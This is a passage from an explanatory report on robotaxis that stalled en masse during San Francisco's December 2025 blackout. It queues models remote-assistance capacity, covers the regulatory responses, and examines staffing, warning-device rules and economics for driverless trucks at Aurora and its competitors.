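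| 1:09 p.m. | The main outage begins; it peaks two hours later and affects about 130,000 customers |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power; city dispatchers start calling its hotline |
| 4 p.m. | Waymo tells the San Francisco Chronicle that it is still serving the city |
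| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual level, and answers slow down |
| 5:46 p.m. | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's co-chief executive about a car blocking a fire truck |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up the recall |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | Reports of stuck cars reach their peak |
| 8:24 p.m. | The co-chief executive tells Lurie that all the locations he reported are clear |

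Waymo resumed service on Sunday afternoon, except where the power was still out.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars spent some time in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. One car could stop several times, so this does not mean that more than 1,500 cars stalled, as some later accounts reported. Waymo points out that some of these stops had nothing to do with dark signals. Even if all of them had, the cars would have crossed more than four dark signals for every long stop.

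The software could evidently handle a dark signal. The 7,000 crossings are weaker evidence that it could do so alone, because Waymo has not disclosed how many needed an agent's approval. Waymo has also not disclosed how long the stops lasted. If each lasted two minutes, the vehicles would have stood still for a total of 53 hours, and the true figure must be higher.

Waymo at first refused to give the CPUC even the number of stops, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo released the figure three weeks later.

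### Emergency crews on hold

The city's records describe three incidents in which Waymo cars got in the way of the fire department. At the substation, firefighters had to move a car so more units could get in. Shortly after 5:14 p.m., a stopped car blocked an ambulance on its way to a call, and the ambulance was 40 minutes late. Staff called Waymo's hotline at 5:28 to ask for the car to be moved, then again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would arrive.

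The third incident was a building fire near Grant Avenue. The first unit arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo car blocked another unit. Dispatchers had already sent two electronic messages telling companies to keep their cars out of the area. They called the hotline at 5:43 and were still on hold ten minutes later.

Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. One person answering all the calls would have been busy for only about half of those five hours, and for less if nobody had needed to hold. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo blamed the slow answers on the surge in requests from its cars, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. This suggests that the same staff handled both the hotline and the cars' requests.

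The hotline had failed before. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

San Francisco identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stopped Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. The city thinks the real number of incidents was much higher, because staff were too busy to record every one. Emergency dispatchers took about 40 per cent more calls than on an average day, and most had nothing to do with driverless cars. The city acknowledges that it cannot fully separate the disruption the cars caused from the effects of the power cut.

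### How a queue can stop most of a fleet

Waymo has not published its request rates, so the following example uses assumed numbers. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars in service and 20 agents on duty, and each request takes an agent 30 seconds. The agents can answer:

20 agents × 120 requests an hour = 2,400 requests an hour.

On a normal day, each car asks for help once per hour of driving. That makes about 1,000 requests an hour, which keep the agents busy about 42 per cent of the time. If the cars need help independently of one another, all 20 agents are busy at once less than 0.1 per cent of the time, so a car hardly ever has to wait and one agent for every 50 cars looks generous.

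Then the power fails, and each car asks six times per hour of driving, or once every ten minutes. If all 1,000 cars kept moving, they would make 6,000 requests an hour, two and a half times as many as the agents can answer. The queue grows until only 400 cars are driving, because 400 cars make exactly 2,400 requests an hour. The agents release 40 cars a minute, so it takes 25 minutes for each of the 1,000 cars to get a turn:

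10 minutes driving + 14.5 minutes waiting + 0.5 minutes being served = 25 minutes.

At any moment, 60 per cent of the fleet is standing still, although no car has broken down and every agent is constantly busy. The queue also builds quickly. If the request rate suddenly jumped from one to six, about 380 cars would be standing still after ten minutes.

A ratio of 50 cars per agent works on a normal day because the cars need help at different times. The larger the fleet, the more evenly requests are spread, so a big company needs fewer agents per car than a small one. A power cut removes this advantage because every car in the area meets the same problem at once, and each additional car lengthens the queue.

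Real streets can be worse than the example because a waiting car blocks the cars behind it. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, saw some robotaxis blocking others in footage of the outage. He suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that agents may need to release particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. An agent might answer the third car in a line while the first is still waiting, and none of the three would move.

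### Too many questions, too few agents or too late a suspension

People who followed the outage disagree about what Waymo should have done differently. Each main explanation corresponds to one number in the example: how often a car asks for help, how many agents there are, or how many cars are on the road.

William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, thought the jams could have been resolved if the cars had been allowed to cross without asking. Waymo partly agreed. It had introduced the checks out of caution in its early days, when it had far fewer cars, and said it was now adapting them to its current scale. In the example, halving the request rate would cut the number of cars standing still from 600 to 200 without extra staff.

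Fewer checks could lead to more mistakes if agents often told the car to wait, for example because a police officer was directing traffic. If they almost always told it to go, the checks mostly added delay. Waymo has not published how often agents told cars to wait.

Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the hearing, wanted Waymo to expand its staff and be able to call on many more people in an emergency, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Doubling the number of agents in the example would have the same effect as halving the requests. Preventing the queue would take at least 48 agents, which would raise labour from 0.02 to about 0.05 human hours per machine hour. That is still very little compared with a driver in every car, but most of the extra agents would have nothing to do on a normal day. At the hearing, Waymo declined to give its ratio of agents to cars.

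Mahmood also objected to relying on agents in the Philippines during a local emergency, but their distance is unlikely to have caused the backlog, and agents outside San Francisco did not lose power.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the outage looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble. With only 420 cars on the road, the agents in the example could keep up even at six requests an hour.

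Waymo's representatives attributed the delay to PG&E's overly optimistic estimates of when power would return and to Waymo's protocol of getting riders to their destinations before pausing service. The protocol is a good reason not to cancel trips in progress, but Waymo could have stopped accepting new ones in the meantime. It kept taking passengers for almost an hour after requests for help surged, and for more than three and a half hours after firefighters had found one of its cars in their way at the substation.

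Suspending service early does not clear the streets at once, because cars on their way to a depot may still have to cross intersections with dark signals. This may partly explain why reports of stuck cars peaked after 6 p.m.

Smith raised two other possibilities: that the cars had lost contact with the agents, or that their software had rejected the agents' advice. The first was plausible because, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the outage had also knocked out cellular networks. Adding agents would not have helped cars that had lost contact. But more than 96 per cent of the long stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog, so a general loss of contact is unlikely to have been the main cause.

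The explanations are compatible, and improving any one of the three numbers would probably have made the evening much less disruptive. Reducing the cars' questions is the cheapest remedy, but it works only for the problem the software has learned to handle. Spare agents and an early suspension can also help with other problems.

### Who moved the cars

Most of the stopped cars needed only an answer or a gap in the traffic. Crews had to retrieve the others, 63 according to SFCTA, including some that had already parked out of the way. If each retrieval took two people half an hour, they would take 63 person-hours in total, nearly as much as Waymo's 70 or so agents work in one hour. The crews also had to drive through the gridlock.

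The city documented at least four incidents in which firefighters or police moved the cars themselves, while Waymo knew of only two. San Francisco Fire Department crews usually start by directing a car with hand signals. If that fails, they speak to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If the company cannot move the car remotely, it can hand over control so that a firefighter can drive it away. Each step takes a firefighter away from the emergency.

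Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's Department of Emergency Management, told the hearing that first responders had become "a default roadside assistance" for the cars. Waymo agreed that it relied on them too much. Speakers at the hearing also discussed paying workers from companies such as the delivery service DoorDash to help stalled cars instead. These workers might already be nearby, but they would need training and access to a car's controls to drive it out of a junction.

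Smith argues that the stops also raise a question about the cars' level of automation. He thinks Level 3 may be a better description than Level 4 if a car waiting for an agent pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not. He has proposed adding a minimum standard to the definition of a safe stop, so that standing still would not automatically qualify.

### Waymo's changes and the Fourth of July

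Waymo has changed both the cars' software and its response to emergencies. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, so staff can act sooner. The company can also mark a region as having a blackout, in which case the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", Waymo's Chinmay Jain told the hearing (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also gave its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first.

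The next big disruption, on 4 July 2026, had a different cause. More than 100,000 people came to watch fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge. Waymo's cars struggled in the growing crowds even before the show, and dozens got stuck afterwards. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports that more than 30 were stranded in the only parking area for the show and blocked it for hours. Some ran out of battery and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Small's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (2026) reports that some people were stuck behind the cars for over three hours.

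This tested whether Waymo could withdraw its cars in time and recover them quickly, and its response was still inadequate on both. It did not test the blackout software, because the signals were working. A car with a flat battery also needs a tow truck, no matter how quickly an agent answers.

Waymo blamed the congestion, which it had only partly caused. The city's transport agency apologised for its own failures that night. But the date and place of the fireworks were public, so Waymo could have predicted the crowd and kept most of its cars away, or made sure that those nearby had enough charge.

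Lurie also wrote in a letter to California's transportation secretary that, according to unspecified reports, "public safety manual overrides did not work as designed" on 4 July (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). If the reports are right, first responders may have been unable to move some of the cars themselves.

By November, Waymo was suspending service earlier. It reduced its fleet before heavy rain on the 18th, then paused service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that several cars still caused traffic jams on flooded streets. Five days later, with more storms and unusually high tides forecast, Waymo stopped service at 4 a.m., before the worst weather arrived. ABC News'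 *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) gives the company's reasons.

Stopping service early prevents a queue of requests for help, but it leaves people without transport when they may need it most. Smith told ABC7 San Francisco that a hospital's emergency technician still has to get to work, so keeping the cars away can only be a short-term solution. Stopping early also doesn't help in an emergency nobody can forecast. Koopman asked what would have happened if the power cut had been an earthquake, when a company might have thousands of cars on the road and no warning.

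### California's rules for emergencies

California passed a law on driverless cars and first responders in 2024, but its main emergency provisions took effect only on 1 July 2026, three days before the fireworks. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) wrote the detailed rules, which address much of what went wrong in December, as California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) and California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describe.

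| Problem in December | Requirement | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatchers waited up to 53 minutes on the hotline | Remote staff who know the car's situation must answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, by phone or through the car | The car may still need a recovery crew |
| A car blocked a fire truck despite two messages to avoid the area | Officials can close an area electronically, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes | A car stuck in traffic cannot leave |
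| Firefighters had to move cars | Companies must give first responders access to a manual override and explain how to use it | Firefighters still do the work, and the override may fail |
| The city did not know how many cars had stopped, where or for how long | Companies must report immobilised cars, including how long they stood and whether they blocked an emergency vehicle | Many long stops do not count |

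The last gap is that the DMV counts a car as immobilised only if it stops in a traffic lane and then has to be retrieved, or driven by someone at the scene or remotely. A car that blocks a junction for 20 minutes until an agent answers, and then drives on by itself, does not count. Under this definition, Waymo would have had to report at most 63 of its 1,593 long stops in December. The CPUC's count includes the others, but in February the city still could not see their locations or durations because Waymo claimed the details were confidential.

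The DMV also gained more ways to enforce its rules. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, which it seldom did because the step was so drastic. It can now reduce the number of cars a company may run in an area, or restrict the hours, routes and weather in which they drive. Fewer cars would reduce the load on agents and recovery crews, so a fleet limit could be a sensible response to a company that has failed in an emergency.

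Neither the Assembly's overview nor the DMV's announcement mentions a minimum number of agents per car. A fixed minimum might not help much, because enough agents to be idle for more than half of a normal day can become too few within minutes of a power cut. A limit on how long cars may wait for an answer during a surge would address the problem more directly, but a regulator would need a way to check beforehand that a company could meet it.

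### Rehearsing the next emergency

Matthew Wansley, a law professor at the Benjamin N. Cardozo School of Law, has proposed ways to do this. In his essay *Backroom Drivers* (abstract in Solum, 2026, *Wansley on Backroom Drivers*), he treats remote staff as critical to safety even when they only give advice, and he lists a surge of requests that overwhelms the system among the risks. He wants regulators to look for unreasonable risks in advance but let companies decide how to manage them. He proposes adversarial audits, emergency simulations and emergency geofencing, the kind of electronic closure that California has now introduced.

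An emergency simulation of the power cut could send requests from several hundred simulated cars to the agents on shift while city dispatchers call the hotline. The company and the regulator would then see how long the cars and the dispatchers waited. In the worked example, ten minutes would be enough to reveal the problem, and no real car would need to stop. In an adversarial audit, outsiders could look for anything that might make every car ask for help at once.

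San Francisco has asked the state for something similar. It wants each company to write an emergency plan that suits the size of its fleet, consult local agencies about it, and update it as the fleet grows. The companies would test these plans with the city in tabletop exercises, and also on the road if the city asks. Smith and Wansley had earlier called for plans that cover lost communications and overwhelmed recovery crews as well as overwhelmed agents.

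A rehearsal can test only the emergencies that somebody has anticipated. Dark signals, a holiday crowd and flooded streets each stopped Waymo's cars for a different reason within a year, and practising for one would not have trained the software for the others. A rehearsal for any of them could still have shown how many cars the company can help or retrieve at once, which matters in all three. San Francisco cannot require such rehearsals itself, because the DMV and the CPUC regulate the cars.

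## Driverless trucks: taking the observer out of the cab

A freight truck can break down on an interstate highway hours from the nearest employee, while a robotaxi that stops in San Francisco is seldom far from a recovery crew. Trucking companies therefore have a reason to send an observer along even when the software does all the driving. Aurora, whose driverless trucks carry freight across Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, has changed its policy on observers twice since 2025.

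### An observer who was not there to intervene

In late April 2025, Aurora began regular deliveries between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driver's seat. Aurora (2025) called this the first commercial self-driving service with heavy trucks on public roads. The service started with two trucks made by PACCAR, the parent company of Peterbilt and Kenworth. On some trips an Aurora employee, called an observer, rode in the back of the cab.

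Less than three weeks later, Aurora moved the observer into the driver's seat (Axios, *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again*, 2025). Aurora's chief executive, Urmson (2025), wrote in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* that PACCAR had asked for the change because of "certain prototype parts" in its trucks. Urmson thought the trucks were safe without anyone in that seat, and cited the nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests behind Aurora's safety case, its structured argument that the trucks are acceptably safe.

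The observer was not a safety operator. An Aurora spokesperson said in Heavy Duty Trucking's *Why Aurora Put Drivers Back Behind the Wheel of Its Autonomous Trucks* (2025) that observers did not intervene while the truck was driving itself. They also had no say in when it pulled over, for example because of rain, a condition for which Aurora had not yet validated its system. Once the truck had stopped on the shoulder, observers could help get it moving again, which the spokesperson said they could do from any seat.

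This makes PACCAR's request hard to understand, because a person who will not intervene gains little from sitting behind the wheel. Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver's Seat* (2025) took the episode to mean that the companies disagreed about whether the service needed a human safeguard in its early days. They may also have been worried about different failures, since Urmson was defending Aurora's automated driving, whereas PACCAR would be responsible for its own parts. Someone in the driver's seat can see a warning light and, whatever the policy, reach the brake. But if PACCAR wanted a real backup, Aurora's instructions undermined it. The operator in Tempe stopped watching the road although that was her job, and these observers had even less reason to stay alert.

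The observer's status also affected how long a truck could run. American truck drivers may drive for 11 hours before they must rest. In February 2026 Aurora added a route of about 1,000 miles between Fort Worth and Phoenix, too long for one driver to cover legally in a day. John Sova of the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of truck-inspection officials, said in Overdrive's *Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane* (2026) that the driving limit would apply to a safety driver but not to an observer with no role in driving. Aurora's observers still followed the rules on working time, and the company gave them lunch and toilet breaks.

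At 60 mph, a driverless truck would cover 1,000 miles in just under 17 hours. A lone human driver would also need a ten-hour rest, making about 27 hours in all. The driverless truck would therefore cut the transit time by about 40 per cent, which is less than the rough halving Aurora has claimed for its trucks but still a large saving for fresh food.

### Two truck makers, two policies

By autumn 2025 Aurora had five driverless trucks and had logged more than 100,000 driverless miles, according to Trucking Dive. On 22 July 2026 it launched a second generation of trucks that run with both front seats empty. The new trucks are made by a different manufacturer, International. Aurora bought them and had Roush, an engineering company, convert them.

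Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026) reported that, six days after the launch, PACCAR's chief executive, Preston Feight, emphasised that the company did not yet plan to take drivers out of its autonomous trucks. Volvo, another partner, plans to start driverless operation of its factory-built trucks in early 2027. Whether someone sits in the front therefore depends partly on who made the truck, even though Aurora supplies the driving software for all three makes.

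The record so far is too short to show which company is right. Aurora reported no collisions attributable to its software in 250,000 driverless miles by January 2026, and *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) puts the total at nearly 440,000 miles by the end of June. Human-driven heavy trucks go tens of millions of miles between fatal crashes, so Aurora would need far more driving to show that its trucks have fewer per mile. Failures of the prototype parts that worried PACCAR could also be too rare to show up in a fleet this small.

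At the end of July Aurora was operating 25 trucks, only a handful of them the new model, and expected to have a couple of hundred by the end of the year.

A roadside assistance specialist may ride in the back seat of Aurora's new trucks on longer routes, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026). Aurora says this person neither drives nor supervises the driving.

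### The rest of a truck driver's job

A truck driver also looks after the truck and its load. When the cab is empty, other people or devices have to do that work.

| Task | With a driver | With an empty cab |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting tyres, brakes and lights | Driver, before leaving | Staff at the terminal |
| Checking the load | Driver, before leaving and on the way | Staff at the terminal; nobody on the way |
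| Fuelling | Driver | Staff at the terminal |
| Warning traffic after a stop | Driver sets out triangles | Flashing beacons on the cab |
| Dealing with police | Driver | Remote staff |
| Handling a blowout | Driver, or a mechanic the driver calls | A crew that remote staff send |

Fuelling is the easiest of the driver's tasks to move elsewhere because, as Aurora notes, a truck can go roughly 1,000 miles on a tank. Inspection is more complicated. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance has designed a programme in which trained staff inspect a driverless truck before it leaves. The truck then transmits the result to roadside inspection stations instead of pulling in at each one.

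That replaces the formal inspection but not what a driver notices later, such as a loose strap or the smell of hot brakes. Federal rules require drivers to recheck many loads within the first 50 miles, and then at least every 150 miles or three hours. Sealed trailers are exempt, so a driverless truck can haul one without missing a required check. A flatbed loaded with pipes would be much harder to automate.

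Police who stop a driverless truck have to deal with someone who is not at the scene. Aurora's command centre oversees the fleet, offers the software suggestions and sends roadside help, but Aurora says the software always keeps control of the truck. An officer who wants to look underneath needs the command centre to confirm that the truck will not move. People at the Australian mines faced the same problem when they approached a stopped haul truck.

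### Triangles or beacons

Warning other traffic became a legal problem for driverless trucks because complying with the federal rule requires someone to get out and walk. A driver who stops on the shoulder must switch on the hazard lights at once and set out three warning devices, usually reflective triangles, within ten minutes. On a divided highway, the devices go about 10, 100 and 200 feet behind the truck. If a bend or the top of a hill hides the truck, the driver must put one farther back, up to 500 feet away.

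Aurora and Waymo, which was also developing trucks at the time, asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) in 2023 for a five-year exemption. They wanted to use flashing beacons on the cab instead, and submitted studies of how drivers respond to such beacons. The law allows an exemption only if the alternative is likely to be at least as safe. FMCSA was not persuaded and refused the request in December 2024. Aurora sued the following month.

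In October 2025 FMCSA gave Aurora a waiver instead. It lasts three months, the agency can renew it, and other carriers can use it if they notify the agency in writing, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso*. The waiver let Aurora plan for trucks with nobody aboard, but a company building hundreds of them needs longer-lasting permission.

Beacons start flashing as soon as the truck needs them, whereas triangles may take ten minutes to put out. Beacons also don't require anyone to walk 200 feet along the edge of a highway, and they are probably easier to see at night.

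The beacon's weak point is a hill or bend, because it is fixed to the cab. A triangle can stand on the near side of a crest, where approaching drivers see it before they can see the truck. At 65 mph, a car takes just over five seconds to cover 500 feet, which gives the driver useful time to slow down or change lanes. The software could avoid stopping just beyond a crest whenever the truck can keep going, but a burst tyre may force it to stop there.

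To test whether beacons are good enough, researchers could park trucks with beacons and trucks with triangles at the same places, including just past a crest, and measure how early approaching drivers slow down or move over. They could do this within weeks, with a person standing by. Counting collisions would take longer, because trucks rarely stop on the shoulder and other vehicles rarely hit them when they do.

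### Why a truck cannot simply stop

The distance a vehicle needs for braking grows with the square of its speed:

braking distance = speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate).

A truck at 65 mph travels 95 feet per second. If braking slows it by 15 feet per second each second, it needs about 300 feet to stop. A taxi at 30 mph with somewhat stronger brakes needs about 50 feet, and a tractor at 3 mph needs a foot or two. A fully loaded truck also weighs up to 80,000 pounds, so at 65 mph it has roughly 70 times as much kinetic energy as the taxi at 30 mph.

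Long-range sensing makes up for much of this. In one of Aurora's examples, the software detected a pedestrian beside the highway more than 300 metres away, or about ten seconds' travel at 65 mph, and the truck slowed when the person ran across. The new trucks' sensors have a range of up to a kilometre.

A driverless tractor can stop where it is and a driverless taxi can often reach a kerb within a block, but a driverless truck on a freeway has to keep steering and braking until it reaches a shoulder. On a bridge or in roadworks there may be no shoulder for some distance, and a truck about 70 feet long needs a large gap to change lanes.

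The truck therefore has to be able to keep driving after something has failed. Roush fits redundant systems to Aurora's International trucks so that a backup can take over if an essential part fails. Remote staff cannot fill this role, since they do not drive Aurora's trucks and transmission delay would make it dangerous for them to do so at highway speed.

### How far away help is

Aurora's software is designed to pull the truck over somewhere safe and resume the trip when it can. If it can't, somebody has to travel to the truck. A truck halfway along the 240-mile route between Dallas and Houston is about two hours from either city at 60 mph. Distances are much longer on the Phoenix route, where Fort Worth and El Paso are about 600 miles apart, so a crew based in one of those cities could need five hours to reach the midpoint.

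A specialist in the back seat can start work within minutes of a breakdown, but carrying one takes more labour than sending a crew when needed. If fetching a crew takes ten hours of travel, carrying a specialist saves labour only if the truck breaks down more than once every ten hours of driving, and a truck that unreliable should not be in service. Aurora has other reasons to send the specialist, such as delivering on time, getting stopped trucks away from fast traffic sooner, and gathering feedback about the new model.

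With a couple of hundred trucks, this would take a couple of hundred people per shift. Aurora is therefore arranging for companies that already repair conventional trucks to cover its fleet. It expected to start using them later in 2026. A local mechanic could arrive much sooner than a crew from El Paso, but would first have to learn how to disable the automation.

### Bot Auto's remote assistants

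Bot Auto, a competitor in Texas, went further and made one 230-mile delivery without a safety driver, an observer or a remote operator, according to the OECD's *Bot Auto Completes First Fully Humanless Commercial Truck Delivery in Texas* (2026).

One delivery does not show that a fleet can operate without people supporting it remotely. In August 2026, Bot Auto committed to using remote assistants based in the United States as it expands, which it presents as a safety measure (Guthrie, 2026, *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations*).

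The commitment came a few months after Senator Markey criticised Waymo's use of agents in the Philippines. But a customer who knows where the assistants are still does not know how many trucks each one covers, or whether they can cope when a storm makes every truck along a corridor pull over at once.

### What an empty cab saves per mile

Aurora aims to charge about $0.85 a mile for its automated driver, compared with roughly $1.00 for a human driver, according to MarketBeat's *Aurora Innovation Touts 250K Incident-Free Driverless Miles, Targets 200+ Trucks in 2026*. The American Transportation Research Institute's *An Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2025) independently supports the human figure, finding that carriers spent about 80 cents a mile on drivers' wages and 20 cents on their benefits in 2024.

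That dollar is the most a carrier could save on labour, because some of the driver's work moves to other people. The example below assumes that trucks average 60 mph and all labour costs $40 an hour. It also assumes that one remote worker covers ten trucks, each trip needs an hour of terminal work, and each truck needs eight hours of roadside help every 20,000 miles.

| Work | 240-mile trip | 1,000-mile trip |
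|---|---|---|
| Remote staff | 7 cents a mile | 7 cents a mile |
| Terminal staff | 17 cents | 4 cents |
| Roadside help | 2 cents | 2 cents |
| Total | About 25 cents | About 12 cents |
| Human hours per machine hour | 0.37 | 0.18 |

On these assumptions, removing the driver saves about 75 cents a mile in labour on the short trip and 88 cents on the long one. The short trip saves less per mile because an hour of inspecting and fuelling at the terminal costs the same however far the truck then goes. A specialist in the back seat would add 67 cents a mile, cancelling most of the saving on either route.

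The customer saves much less, because most of the benefit goes to Aurora as its fee. Aurora has so far owned and operated the trucks, but it expects customers to buy and run them from 2027. If the 85 cents covers remote and roadside staff and the customer pays for terminal work, the short trip costs $1.02 a mile, slightly more than with a human driver, and the long one costs 89 cents. Customers on short routes would need another benefit, such as running the truck day and night.

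Bad weather also reduces the gain from running day and night. Rain, fog and high winds kept Aurora's fleet off the road about 40 per cent of the time in 2025. The company says its February software can handle these conditions. If it can, that may improve the economics more than any further cut in staff. These sums exclude the cost of developing the software. Aurora lost $270 million in the second quarter of 2026, on revenue of $2 million.

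### California's permits and the Teamsters' suit

Most of Aurora's routes are in Texas. California banned tests of autonomous vehicles over 10,000 pounds until 28 April 2026. In August the state's DMV issued its first permits for heavy autonomous trucks, to Aurora and its competitor Kodiak AI. Popa (2026) reports in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that a safety driver must stay behind the wheel. The trucks must also avoid roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less unless they are on a direct route between destinations.

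Companies are supposed to progress from testing with a driver to testing without one, and then to commercial service. The DMV's 2025 draft required heavy vehicles to cover 500,000 test miles before moving to the next stage. Five trucks, each driving 2,000 miles a week, would take nearly a year to reach that total. Kodiak began with a handful of trucks, mostly around its Mountain View office. By late September it was hauling produce between Fresno and Los Angeles.

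Kodiak was also still using an observer in Texas. It reported that its trucks were completing the Dallas–Houston run without the observer taking control, and it planned to remove the observer by the end of 2026. Unlike Aurora's observers, Kodiak's evidently could take over, so a run without a takeover is some evidence that the software worked, though weaker evidence if the observer had stopped paying close attention.

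Teamsters California, part of the union that represents many truck drivers, sued the DMV on 5 August, days before the agency granted the permits. The union asked a court in Alameda County to repeal the rules. It argues that the DMV avoided its duty to study and publish the economic effects of driverless heavy trucks, and did not properly weigh the danger to other road users.

The companies emphasise what the rules make possible. Kodiak's chief executive, Don Burnette, called them "a major unlock for freight innovation" (Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*). The DMV presented them as stronger oversight. Its main protections for other road users are the required safety driver and staged testing.

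These protections do not address the union's economic complaint. Safety drivers would still have jobs in the cab during the first stage, but CBS News notes that the rules also let companies seek permits to deploy trucks without them. If the union wins only on the missing study, the DMV could do the study and adopt similar rules again. The study would have to estimate how many driving jobs would disappear, how many would open up in terminals, control rooms and repair crews, and whether any of the new jobs would be in California.
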